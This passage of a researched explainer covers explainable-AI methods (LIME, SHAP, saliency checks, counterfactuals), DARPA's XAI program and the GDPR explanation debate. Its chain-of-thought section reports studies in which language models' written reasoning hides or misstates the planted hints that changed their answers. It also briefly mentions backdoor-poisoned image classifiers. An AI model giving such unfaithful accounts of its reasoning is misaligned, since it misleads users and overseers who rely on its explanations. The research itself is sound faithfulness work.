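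Formally, the explanation is the simple model *g* that makes this sum as small as possible:

*L*(*f*, *g*, π) + Ω(*g*), where *L* = Σ π(*z*) × (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*))²

The sum in *L* runs over the altered copies *z*. For each copy, *f*(*z*) is the black-box model's output, *g*(*z*) is the simple model's, and π(*z*) is the weight. *L* therefore measures how unfaithful the explanation is near the original input. Ω penalizes complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues used linear formulas and made this penalty infinite for any formula with more than a fixed number of parts, often 10. The person sees those parts and their coefficients.

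One example in the LIME paper was a program that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism". It was right on 94% of test messages, but LIME showed that it relied on words like "Posting", which came from the message headers and happened to appear almost only in the atheism group. Its accuracy was 57.3% on web pages about religion. A version trained on cleaned-up messages scored lower on the original test (88.6%) but higher on the web pages (69.0%), and most people who saw explanations for both could tell which was better.

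In another experiment, people without machine-learning training marked words in the explanations that the model should not use, and the researchers retrained it without those words. After three rounds of under four minutes each, the model did much better on the web pages. This partly addressed the problem Kulesza and colleagues had left open, because the users corrected a model they could not have read. But they could only delete words, and the researchers had to retrain the model each time.

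### The husky and the wolf

In the best-known test of LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad model to tell wolves from huskies. They chose 20 training photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. The model then predicted "wolf" whenever the background was snowy or light at the bottom.

Graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course looked at ten predictions from a model that classified pictures as wolves or huskies. Eight were correct, but the model had mistaken a husky in snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky. Of the 27 students, 10 trusted the model to work well in the real world, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. The students then saw the same pictures with LIME's explanations, which for the misclassified husky showed little but patches of snow. Afterward, only 3 trusted the model, and 25 mentioned snow.

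So explanations can help people with some training find a fault in a model. The rise from 12 to 25 is large, but no comparison group looked at the ten pictures a second time without explanations, and being asked the same questions again may have made some students more suspicious. The study also didn't include a good model, so the results would have looked the same if explanations simply made people warier of every model. The students judged the model as a whole. They did not have to decide whether a particular animal was a wolf using advice from the model that was sometimes wrong, which is closer to what a doctor or a loan officer does.

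Reliance on snow was also an easy fault to show, because snow occupies a definite part of the picture. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if a model called photographs "retro" because of their sepia tone, no selection of patches could explain its predictions.

### SHAP

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treated explanation as a problem of dividing credit. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley had worked out a way to divide what a team earns among its members. In SHAP, the features are the team and the model's output is the earnings. The credit for feature *i* is

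φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! × (|*F*| − |*S*| − 1)! / |*F*|! ] × [ *f*(*S* with *i*) − *f*(*S*) ]

*F* is the set of all features, and |*F*| is its size. The sum runs over every set *S* that does not contain *i*, including the empty set, and *f*(*S*) is the output when the model has only the features in *S*. The last bracket is the change in output when feature *i* is added to *S*. The fraction is the share of all possible orderings of the features in which exactly those in *S* come before *i*. The sum is therefore the average change in output from adding *i*, taken over all orderings.

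Lundberg and Lee give an example with two symptoms. A sickness score is 0 for a patient with neither fever nor cough, 5 for a patient with one of them, and 2 for a patient with both. For a patient with both, there are two orders:

| Order | Fever adds | Cough adds |
|---|---|---|
| **Fever, then cough** | 5 − 0 = 5 | 2 − 5 = −3 |
| **Cough, then fever** | 2 − 5 = −3 | 5 − 0 = 5 |
| **Average (SHAP value)** | 1 | 1 |

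The two values add up to the patient's score of 2. Lundberg and Lee described this scoring rule to people online and asked them to divide the credit. Their answers matched SHAP much better than they matched LIME or DeepLIFT, another attribution method. This shows that SHAP divides credit as people would when they already know the rule, but not that it helps them understand a model they don't know.

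SHAP's main attraction was Lundberg and Lee's proof that, among methods that explain an output as a sum of feature scores, only Shapley values have three properties that seem hard to object to. First, the scores plus a starting value must equal the output. Second, a missing feature must get a score of zero. Third, if a model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before to every combination of other features, that feature's score must not fall.

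Calculating Shapley values exactly is rarely practical, because 30 features already form more than a billion sets. One shortcut, Kernel SHAP, approximates the values by using LIME's fitting procedure with different weights. Most models also can't run with features missing, so SHAP fills the gaps with values from other cases and averages the outputs. It usually assumes that the features are independent, so a medical model can end up being run on impossible cases, such as a newborn who weighs 80 kilograms.

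### Maps that ignore the model

People had mostly judged saliency maps by eye, and a map that highlights the dog looks like a good explanation of "dog". In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether the maps depended on the network. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the top down, until nothing it had learned was left. If a map explains the trained network, it should change greatly when the weights are randomized.

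Plain derivatives and Grad-CAM passed this test. Guided Backpropagation, a variant that discards negative values at each layer as it works backward, failed because its maps barely changed even when every weight was random. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Guided Backpropagation maps by Grad-CAM maps, also failed. Integrated Gradients had a mixed result. The signs of its scores soon had no relation to the original ones, but the outline of a bird remained visible because the method multiplies its derivatives by the image itself.

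In their other test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on images with shuffled labels. These networks memorized the labels and learned nothing about what the images showed, yet Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit. An edge detector, which traces outlines without a trained model, produced pictures much like those from the failing methods. A radiologist shown such a map would see the outline of an organ and might reasonably conclude that the network was using the right part of the image.

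*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that these results depend on the images. In an ordinary photograph, any sensible map would highlight the main object, so the correct maps for two very different networks may be similar. The paper's experiments used images containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. On these images, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed. This is a fair defense of the method, but it also means that the original test can't show which maps are faithful. The paper notes that the correct map is generally unknown.

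### Disagreement and impossibility

When two explanation methods disagree, it is hard to choose between them without a known correct answer. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Of these, 22 routinely applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed, for example about which features mattered most. One had seen a bankruptcy count toward a loan denial in one explanation and against denial in another. Krishna and colleagues then showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favorite method, or did not know how to choose.

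Two methods can give different results without either being wrong. In Lundberg and Lee's example, SHAP gives fever a score of +1. But if the patient's fever went away, the sickness score would rise from 2 to 5, so by that measure fever contributes −3. LIME's result depends on its weights. If it gives a weight of 1 to the patient with both symptoms, 0.5 to each version with one symptom, and 0.1 to the version with neither, the best-fitting linear formula gives fever −1.4. With equal weights, it gives +1. A doctor who wants to know what would happen if the fever went away needs the −3, and SHAP's +1 would be misleading.

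Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this problem is very general. Their result covers methods, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients, whose scores must add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over some baseline, and which must treat features separately when the model does. For example, a loan model might use only income. If its output for an applicant is 0.6 and the average is 0.4, income must get a score of +0.2, whether a slightly higher income would raise or lower that applicant's output.

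Bilodeau and colleagues show that, for models as flexible as neural networks, someone who sees only such attributions can't be sure of predicting how the model responds to small changes in a given case any better than by guessing at random. The theorem concerns the worst case and does not apply to linear models, but the methods also did poorly in experiments on real data. They recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and testing it directly, for example by changing the applicant's income and running the model again. Counterfactual explanations answer that kind of question by reporting a change that would have altered the outcome.

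*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) adds a computer-checked proof about ranking features by importance. Suppose two features carry nearly the same information, such as a person's income and the tax they pay. One training run may produce a model that relies mostly on income, and another an equally accurate model that relies mostly on tax. No ranking of the two features can stay the same between runs and be faithful to both models, so the only way to avoid the conflict is to leave them unranked. A bank that retrains its model every month could therefore give the same applicant different main reasons in March and April, even though its explanation method worked correctly both times.

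### Reasoning in words

Language models can write out their reasoning before they answer. This chain of thought looks much more like an explanation than a colored map does, and it requires no separate method. But Anthropic's experiment with misleading hints showed that it can leave out what influenced the answer.

Researchers can test whether a model's reasoning is faithful without looking inside the model. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) summarizes experiments in which Lanham and colleagues (2023) deleted the reasoning, added mistakes to it, paraphrased it or replaced it with meaningless filler. If a model gives the same answer after researchers add a serious mistake to its reasoning, the answer probably did not depend on that reasoning. Researchers can also plant a hint, as Anthropic did.

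Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, added hints to questions, such as "A Stanford Professor thinks the answer is B." They asked each question with and without the hint, kept the cases where the hint changed the answer, and had another language model judge whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence. One question was which culture had been known as the temple-mound builders. The right answer is Mississippian, but the hint pointed to Hohokam. In one response, the reasoning favored Mississippian and then deferred to the professor. Another response falsely stated that the Hohokam were associated with the temple-mound builders and did not mention the professor.

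Responses from DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, cited the professor's influence in 59% of such cases, compared with 7% for DeepSeek's ordinary chat model. The advantage was smaller for other hints. When the user merely objected, "I don't think that is right. Are you sure?", almost no model's reasoning cited the objection as the cause of the changed answer.

Chua and Evans suggest the difference comes from training. DeepSeek-R1's training mainly rewarded correct answers, whatever the reasoning looked like. Developers of chat models have usually rewarded whole responses, including the reasoning, based on whether people would like them. Companies don't publish their reward systems, so Chua and Evans used GPT-4o to score responses instead. Its scores strongly favored responses that left out the hint. This evidence is indirect, but it fits Herman's warning about optimizing explanations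 for what people prefer.

In a larger test, *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) gave 12 reasoning models with downloadable weights 498 multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint. Among answers influenced by a hint, the share whose reasoning acknowledged it ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted this share better than its size did. A keyword search found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers, so a user who reads just the answer will usually not learn about the hint.

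These percentages are rough. Young reports that three automatic ways of judging the same 10,276 responses gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Mentioning a hint is also a low standard, because reasoning can mention the hint and still misdescribe everything else. Real questions also seldom contain planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) avoids planted hints by using pairs of contradictory questions. If a model answers yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, and yes again when the rivers are swapped, at least one of its arguments is probably a rationalization. Reasoning models did better on this test too, but were not entirely faithful.

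Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a model from its internal computations rather than from its own account of them. One common tool is a probe, a small program trained to read a fact from a model's activations. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) reports Mirtaheri and Belkin's finding that probes applied before a model had written any reasoning could predict whether it would use a hint, and did so as well as a language model that read the full reasoning. Probes applied after the reasoning did better. In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) use derivatives between layers to describe in words how ideas emerge and move through a model as it writes, then train a classifier on the result to detect unfaithful reasoning. So far, work like this mainly serves researchers. Ehsan and Riedl ask how knowing what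 activates neuron 2142 would help a high-school student with his homework.

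## What did DARPA's explainable AI program try, and what did it find?

The US defense research agency DARPA wanted explanations that would help the people who use AI systems, such as intelligence analysts, as well as the engineers who build them. It planned its explainable AI program in 2015, called for proposals in August 2016 and funded twelve research teams from May 2017 to 2021. The program aimed to help users "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems, according to the program manager's slides for prospective applicants, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016).

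Gunning listed six questions a user might have: why the system acted as it did, why it didn't do something else, when it succeeds, when it fails, when to trust it, and how to correct its mistakes. A saliency map helps answer only the first, at best. The questions about success, failure and trust are about the whole system, so a user can't answer them from an explanation of one output.

DARPA chose two problem areas. In data analysis, a system flags items of interest in large amounts of video, images and text, and an analyst decides which to report and which are false alarms. In autonomy, a system such as a drone learns to carry out simulated missions, and an operator reviews what it did and decides which future tasks to give it.

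### Twelve teams

The program addressed three problems: how to build explainable models, how to design interfaces that present the explanations, and what people psychologically need from an explanation. Eleven teams worked on the first two together. Gunning expected each team to pair machine-learning researchers with specialists in human-computer interaction, on a budget of $800,000 to $2 million a year.

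Gunning and Aha describe the eleven teams' varied methods in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*. Some teams modified deep networks. Raytheon BBN, for example, matched individual units in a network to concepts such as wheels and handlebars, so that its system could list an object's two wheels and handlebars as the reason for classifying it as a bicycle. Others used models with a more readable structure, or fitted a simple model to a black box, as LIME does. Rutgers University's program searched the training data for the few examples that would best teach a person how the model had reached its conclusion. DARPA assumed that the most accurate models are often the hardest to explain, and it wanted to offer developers a range of compromises between accuracy and explainability.

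The twelfth team studied the psychology of explanation. Its members were Robert Hoffman, Gary Klein, Shane Mueller and William Clancey, according to Clancey's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Research*. Almost 40 years earlier, Clancey had found that MYCIN's rules taught students very little. DARPA asked the team to summarize existing theories of explanation, turn them into a computational model that could predict how well an explanation would work, and check the predictions against the other teams' results.

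### The evaluation plan

Gunning and Aha argued that no automatic measure can show whether an explanation works, so the teams had to test their systems on people. The plan was to measure users' satisfaction, mental models, task performance and trust. The aim for trust was for users to know when to rely on the system and when not to.

It also called for four experimental conditions. One group used the new system with its explanations, and another used the same system without them, so comparing the two shows what the explanations contribute. A third group received partial explanations, which could show which parts mattered. The fourth used the best available conventional system, which explained nothing. This last comparison matters because an explanation may improve people's decisions with a mediocre model and still leave them worse off than if they had used a more accurate model with no explanation.

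Gunning also planned for the teams to compete on common test problems in the second half of the program. The organizers dropped this plan because they came to see more value in trying many approaches on many kinds of problems. Instead, the evaluators at the Naval Research Laboratory developed a system for scoring how well each team had designed its user study. The scoring probably improved the studies, but without a common task, nobody could tell which of the eleven approaches explained best.

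### The Hoffman scales

The psychology team supplied the measures. In *Metrics for Explainable AI*, Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018) hypothesized that a good explanation satisfies users and improves their mental model, and that a better mental model leads to appropriate trust and better performance. They proposed a separate measure for each step, since any of them could fail.

"Metrics for Explainable AI: Challenges and Prospects" distinguishes the goodness of an explanation from users' satisfaction with it. Independent researchers judge goodness with a checklist, without any user present. Satisfaction is how well users feel they understand the system after working with it. On the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, users rate how far they agree with statements such as "This explanation of how the [software, algorithm, tool] works has sufficient detail." Other statements cover whether the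 explanation seems complete, is useful for the user's goals, and helps the user judge when to trust the system.

To check the scale, Hoffman and colleagues asked 35 people at a DARPA meeting whether each statement was essential, useful or unnecessary for measuring satisfaction. They converted the answers to scores from -1 to +1, where a score above zero means that more than half the raters favored the statement. Average scores for the different professional groups ranged from 0.43 to 0.60, with a recommended minimum of 0.50. The raters found one statement, about irrelevant details, confusing. Responses were highly consistent across statements (Cronbach's alpha of 0.86, where 1 is the maximum).

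In a second test, eight students and junior researchers rated good and bad explanations of things like cruise control. The good ones averaged 42.75 points and the bad ones 30.00, but with so few people the difference was not significant by the usual standard (p < 0.08). Hoffman and colleagues concluded that the scale was valid, which seems a stronger conclusion than the evidence supports. The raters in the first test were mostly researchers and engineers, not the end users the program was for. The bad explanations in the second test were sparse and contained irrelevant details as well as errors, so the test doesn't show how people would rate a fluent, detailed, but false explanation.

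Hoffman and colleagues described about a dozen methods for studying users' mental models, such as asking people to predict the system's next output, draw a diagram of how it works, or find mistakes in an explanation. They recommended using more than one because the results can disagree. In earlier research, people who drew adequate diagrams of a system were not necessarily better at predicting what it would do, and operators could run a simulated industrial process well while misunderstanding it. Hoffman and colleagues also wrote a short checklist for finding out why a user had asked for an explanation, with options such as "I was surprised by the AI's actions and want to know what I missed."

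Hoffman and colleagues' trust scale combined statements from older questionnaires about automation, for example about whether the system is reliable and whether the user is wary of it. Most earlier studies had measured trust once, at the end. The researchers wanted repeated measurements because a single bizarre mistake by a deep network can make a user distrust everything it does afterward. They considered justified mistrust as valuable as justified trust.

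They were less consistent about performance. They proposed counting correct decisions and comparing them with current practice, but they also suggested that the most powerful test of a system might be how easy it is to get people to adopt it. In the same passage, they acknowledged that many users may be satisfied with shallow explanations. If so, people could adopt a system for bad reasons. Acceptance, which researchers had used to judge expert systems, had the same weakness.

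### 12,700 participants

About 12,700 people took part in the program's user studies, according to *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a 2021 presentation by Turek, who succeeded Gunning as program manager. Researchers guided about 1,900 of them through the studies in person or by video. The other 10,800 worked unsupervised, for instance on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay.

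Turek's main lessons from these studies were that users prefer systems that explain their decisions, that explanations improve performance only when a task is hard enough for people to need help, and that explanations help most in unusual cases and when the AI is wrong. Interpreting an explanation also takes mental effort, which can make performance worse.

The lesson about wrong answers would be the most important if it held generally, because rejecting wrong advice is half of appropriate reliance. But Turek gave no figures for it, and many people in the earlier expert-system experiments had accepted wrong advice without studying it. The preference for explanations is easier to believe, but it is weak evidence that explanations help.

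Some individual results have a similar gap. Rutgers worked with GE Healthcare on a program that detects pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, in medical images. To explain a diagnosis, the program displayed similar images that it had classified as showing or not showing the condition. In a user study, radiologists were better at predicting the program's answer than at identifying the condition. They therefore had a fairly good mental model of the program, but predicting its output is a proxy task, a substitute for the real decision. A radiologist may correctly predict the program's diagnosis without realizing that it is wrong.

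Carnegie Mellon University built a tool for finding "poisoned" image classifiers, in which an attacker has planted a hidden trigger that causes wrong answers. A person using the tool did better than the automated detectors available in September 2020. Explanation suits this task well because the user is looking for a fault in the model.

Explanation methods also improved some models directly, without users having to understand the explanations. The University of California, Berkeley, developed Guided Zoom, which checks whether an image classifier uses the same kind of evidence it relied on in training, and corrects some of its answers. Accuracy rose from 82.3% to 85.0% on birds and from 87.5% to 88.9% on aircraft.

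### After-Action Review for AI

Oregon State University reported its studies in the most detail, including those with disappointing results. *From "No Clear Winner" to an Effective XAI Process*, by Dodge, Anderson and colleagues, describes how the team began with a simple strategy game in which an AI-controlled tank chose which of four areas to attack. The 124 participants saw saliency maps, bars showing the rewards the AI expected from each action, both, or neither. Only participants who saw both types of explanation described the AI's reasoning significantly better than those who saw neither. In all four groups, success at predicting the AI's next move varied widely from one decision to the next and showed no sign of improving over 14 decisions.

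The team suspected that people couldn't form a coherent picture of the AI because the AI had no coherent model of the game. They built a new agent, for a version of the strategy game StarCraft II, that predicted the results of its possible moves and its opponent's replies. The explanation showed part of the resulting tree of predictions. In a study of 22 students, the 11 who saw the tree made 48 comments that used the explanation to discuss the AI's reasoning. The 11 who saw an explanation without predictions made 20 such comments.

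Dodge and colleagues noticed that participants were also spending effort working out how to use the explanations, so they adapted the After-Action Review, a debriefing method the US Army developed in the 1970s. In After-Action Review for AI, a facilitator first explains the setting and the AI's objective. For each decision, the user then considers what should happen, watches what does happen, explains why, and records what they learned. At the end, the user draws general conclusions about the AI.

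*Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI* (Khanna, Dodge and colleagues, 2022) tested the procedure on 65 people who had played strategy games but had never taken a class in AI. They all watched the same game, knowing that the AI would lose, and looked for flaws in its reasoning using the same explanations. The explanations contained ten flaws, all based on mistakes the AI had made, though the researchers exaggerated some to make them easier to notice. In one, the AI predicted that its opponent would have two new troops of a certain type, although the opponent's only building for them could produce just one per round.

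All participants predicted the AI's moves. Those using the review procedure also had to say why the AI had acted as it did and what they would change, and to finish examining each possible move before starting the next.

| Average per person | With the procedure | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| **Problems reported** | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| **Share of the ten flaws found** | 23.3% | 8.0% |
| **Share of reports that identified a real flaw** | 17.9% | 11.6% |

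All three differences were statistically significant. Khanna and colleagues describe people with the procedure as about six times as likely to find a given flaw, but that is an odds ratio, and the average share of flaws found was about three times as high. People without the procedure found fewer than one of the ten flaws on average, while people with it found about two. More than four-fifths of the problems they reported were still not among the ten.

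Both groups had explanations, so the experiment measured the value of the procedure, not of the explanations. People without the procedure still missed 92% of the flaws, even with a tutorial of 30 to 40 minutes and an accurate display of the AI's reasoning. Dodge and colleagues concluded that understanding an AI is a kind of learning, so researchers should design explanations as education, with exercises and a learning goal.

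### Advice to a self-driving car

DARPA's original plan gave little weight to the last of its six questions, about correcting errors. Gunning's list of measures included correctability only as "Extra Credit". The question nevertheless led to one of the results the program's managers found most interesting.

*Grounding Human-to-Vehicle Advice for Self-driving Vehicles* (2019) describes a driving model from Berkeley that accepts advice in ordinary language. The model connects the words to the camera image and adjusts how it controls the car. It also highlights the parts of the scene that influence its output, so a passenger can see whether it has taken the advice. Turek reports that advice in the form of written rules made the car safer by adding knowledge the model had not learned, and that such advice increased users' trust significantly more than explanations alone.

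This fits the earlier finding that people have little interest in explanations from systems they can't control. But greater trust is a success only to the extent that the car is trustworthy. If the advice made the car safer, some of the added trust was justified, though a passenger might also come to trust a car that followed bad advice. Turek gave no figures for safety or trust, so it is hard to judge whether they rose in proportion.

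### Verdicts from inside the program

When the program ended in 2021, its managers acknowledged that the computational model of explanation had been too ambitious, although the psychology team's descriptive account had helped the other teams design their studies. They had found no explanation method that suited everyone, and they thought systems that adapt explanations to each user were still far off. They wrote that the field still needed well-established measures of whether an explanation works, although providing them had been one of the program's goals. They also reported evidence that training a model to explain itself can improve its accuracy, and they found that the most effective teams combined computer scientists with psychologists or specialists in human-computer interaction.

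One team's account, *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, And Bad Mental Models*, also reports that many of the game-playing agents that scored well were extremely brittle and did not lend themselves to explanation, a problem that no interface can fix.

The psychologists were harsher about the field as a whole. In *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, Mueller, Veinott and colleagues (2021) complained that developers typically started with an untested idea about what makes a good explanation, such as simplicity, then built an algorithm to carry it out. Often nobody checked whether the algorithm helped users do anything, so its "explainability remains unproven." Developers also tended to ignore 40 years of research going back to expert systems. The group, which included Clancey, recommended starting from what users need to know and letting them explore a system's failures as well as its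 successes.

The team also became more selective about measurement. In 2018 it had offered instruments for measuring explanation goodness, satisfaction, mental models, curiosity, trust and performance. Hoffman (2022) advised researchers not to try to measure everything and to set a high bar for an AI's practical value. Klein, Hoffman and colleagues (2023) argued in *"Minimum Necessary Rigor" in empirically evaluating human–AI work systems* that testing a prototype can't require a long series of large, complex experiments. This is sensible for a team that needs to improve a design quickly, but a small, simple study is less likely to detect whether an explanation makes people accept more wrong answers.

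### What can be credited to the program

The managers claimed that the program had stimulated explanation research, both its own and other people's. That is plausible, but interest was already growing when the program began. LIME, which Gunning and Aha cite as an example of one of their three strategies, had come out in 2016. Nobody can say how much of the later research would have happened without the program.

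The use of the Hoffman scales is easier to document. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (2023), for example, used the recommended trust items in a study of self-driving cars, asking people whether they agreed with statements such as "I feel safe relying on a self-driving car." Half the participants answered before seeing explanations and half afterward, so the study did not follow the advice to measure each person's trust repeatedly.

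The scales' popularity may also have made it easier for researchers to rely on questionnaires alone. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, 2025) cites research which found that neither subjective ratings nor tests of people's mental models predict well how explanations affect the joint performance of people and AI. If so, the last link in Hoffman and colleagues' original chain of hypotheses is weak, and researchers have to measure performance directly. The 2018 paper had warned that this link needed testing.

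DARPA's statement of its goal has lasted better than any of its methods. Simone Stumpf, who had worked on EluciDebug, returned to that 2016 goal in a 2025 talk, "Why are so many studies measuring XAI wrong?", summarized in *Explainability in Focus*. The goal was for explanations to give users without AI expertise a better understanding of a system and lead to appropriate trust.

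## Does European law give a right to an explanation?

DARPA wanted explanations for the people who use AI systems, while European lawmakers were concerned with the people affected by the systems' outputs, such as a loan applicant who sees only the bank's refusal. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), adopted in April 2016 and applied since May 2018, controls how organizations use personal data. Lawyers and computer scientists argued for more than eight years about whether it entitles that applicant to an explanation.

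### The wording

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects or affects them to a similar degree. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorizes it, or the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the organization must still provide safeguards, including "at least" the right to have a human intervene, to express one's point of view and to contest the decision. The article does not contain the word "explanation".

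When an organization makes decisions of the kind Article 22 covers, Articles 13, 14 and 15 give people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the significance and "envisaged consequences" of the processing. Articles 13 and 14 require the organization to provide this information without being asked, around the time it obtains the data. Article 15 lets people request it, including after a decision.

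Only Recital 71 refers to an explanation of a decision. It repeats the three safeguards from Article 22 and adds a fourth, "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment". Courts use recitals, the numbered paragraphs in the preamble to an EU law, to interpret the articles, but recitals don't create rights of their own.

### The dispute

In June 2016, two months after the law's adoption, Goodman and Flaxman told machine-learning researchers in *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"* (2016) that it would "effectively create" such a right. They noted that a company breaking the law could face a fine of €20 million or 4% of its global revenue, whichever was greater. They based the right on the "meaningful information" in Articles 13 and 14 and acknowledged that recitals are not law. They thought an adequate explanation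 would at least show how the input features relate to the predictions, so that people could find out, for example, whether a model was less likely to recommend a loan to someone from a minority.

Goodman and Flaxman moved quickly from the phrase "the logic involved" to the idea of explaining an algorithm's decision. But the phrase could mean either how the system works in general or why it reached a particular result, and most of the later dispute was about this distinction.

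Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued in 2017 that the GDPR creates only a "right to be informed" about how an automated decision-making system works in general. Their best evidence is that Article 22 lists the same safeguards as the non-binding Recital 71, but leaves out the explanation. An earlier draft had included a right to explanation, so the legislators seem to have left it out of the binding text on purpose.

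This argument is strong for Article 22, although "at least" makes its list of safeguards a minimum. It also works for Articles 13 and 14, since an organization that informs people when it obtains their data can't explain a decision it hasn't made yet. The argument is weaker for Article 15. That article uses the same wording, and "envisaged consequences" still seems to refer to the future, but a rejected applicant who makes a request can ask about a specific decision the organization has already made.

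Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied the same year that the plain text does support a right to explanation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) summarizes their position as holding that the GDPR's rights together required explanation in practice. A general description of a scoring system is not very meaningful to someone it has just rejected, and the right to contest a decision is hard to use without knowing what might be wrong with it. This argument explains the law's purpose better than it explains the phrase "the logic involved", which remains ambiguous.

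On any of these readings, the right would be narrow because it would cover only "solely" automated decisions. A Sepsis Watch alert, for example, would not qualify because a doctor makes the diagnosis.

Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale were more concerned with whether the right would help anyone. In the title of their 2017 paper, they called it "Probably Not the Remedy You Are Looking For", and in *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018) they asked whether to replace it with a "right to better decisions". The GDPR's wording partly supports their doubts. Under Article 15, the person who received the bad decision has to request the information, understand it and find the mistake. A single explanation also can't show whether a lender rejects women more often than men with the same finances.

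### Counterfactual explanations

Wachter and Mittelstadt did not think the law required explanations of individual decisions, but they still wanted people to have them. With the computer scientist Chris Russell, they proposed counterfactual explanations, which describe a small change to the input that would have changed the decision. Organizations could give these explanations without disclosing how their models work. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) gives the example of a bank telling an applicant who earns £30,000 that an income of £45,000 would have been enough for the loan.

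They wanted such explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, and find out what to change to get a better result next time. None of these aims requires people to understand the model.

To find a counterfactual, a program searches for an altered input *x*′ that makes this sum as small as possible:

λ × (*f*(*x*′) − *y*′)² + *d*(*x*, *x*′)

Here *x* is the person's real data, *f* is the model and *y*′ is the desired output. The first term is a penalty for missing that output, and λ sets its size. The second term is the distance between the real and the altered data. Wachter and colleagues suggest measuring it as

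*d*(*x*, *x*′) = Σ |*x*ₖ − *x*′ₖ| / MADₖ

where the sum runs over the features *k*. MAD, the median absolute deviation, measures how much a feature typically varies between people. If five applicants earn £20,000, £28,000, £35,000, £45,000 and £90,000, the median is £35,000. Their distances from it are £15,000, £7,000, £0, £10,000 and £55,000, and the median of those distances is £10,000. The one high earner has little influence on this figure.

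Suppose a bank uses an invented model with two features, both in thousands of pounds:

score = 0.02 × income − 0.05 × debt + 0.1

It lends to anyone who scores at least 0.5. An applicant with an income of 30 and a debt of 10 scores 0.2. If the MAD is 10 for income and 3 for debt, these are three of the changes that would be enough:

| | Income | Debt | Score | Distance in £ thousands | Distance using MAD |
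|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Higher income** | 45 | 10 | 0.5 | 15 | 1.5 |
| **Lower debt** | 30 | 4 | 0.5 | 6 | 2.0 |
| **Half of each change** | 37.5 | 7 | 0.5 | 10.5 | 1.75 |

The program picks the higher income because its MAD distance is smallest. This measure tends to favor changes to a few features over small changes to many, which makes the explanation easier to state. The program approaches the answer by raising λ in steps. When λ is 10, the penalty for missing the target is small, and the best *x*′ has an income of only £32,500. Raising λ to 100 gives £43,750, and raising it to 1,000 gives £44,875, which is close enough to £45,000.

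The table also shows a weakness, which is that the reason the applicant hears depends on how the bank chooses to measure distance. If the bank measured it in plain pounds, it would tell the applicant to pay off £6,000 of debt and wouldn't mention income. Both statements are faithful to the model. Wachter and colleagues therefore recommend giving several varied counterfactuals, which also helps when the first one concerns something the person can't change.

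They tried the method on data about law students. A small neural network with 941 weights predicted first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam score, and the program looked for changes to a student's data that would produce an average prediction. With plain squared distances, it gave some students a race of 0.3 or −0.4, although the data used only 0 for white and 1 for Black. When the researchers restricted race to those two values, the program changed one student's grade-point average from 2.7 to 8.4. Adjusting the distance for how much each feature varies brought the grades back into a normal range.

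For Black students, the counterfactuals changed their race to white. One Black student had a grade average of 3.3, an exam score of 28, and a below-average prediction. To reach an average prediction, the program raised the grade average to 3.4 and the exam score to 33.4, and changed the student's race to white. Such a result is evidence that the model treats people differently by race, and it could give a student grounds to contest a decision. The same model produced counterfactuals for white students that left race unchanged, so a counterfactual that doesn't mention race does not show that race was irrelevant. Wachter and colleagues thought statistics on many decisions were better for finding systematic bias, which is close to Edwards and Veale's objection.

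The method also did not yet work reliably for images. Researchers trying to fool image classifiers already used much the same calculation, and the smallest change that turns one label into another is often barely visible, so telling someone about it explains nothing. Even for loans, the proposal rested on calculations and included no test of whether rejected applicants understood their situation better or got a better result next time.

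### What the courts decided

Two credit cases eventually brought the GDPR question to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which interprets EU law for national courts. The first concerned SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores. *CJEU, judgment of 7 December 2023, C-634/21, SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* describes a consumer who was refused credit because of a SCHUFA score and asked for information about the logic involved.

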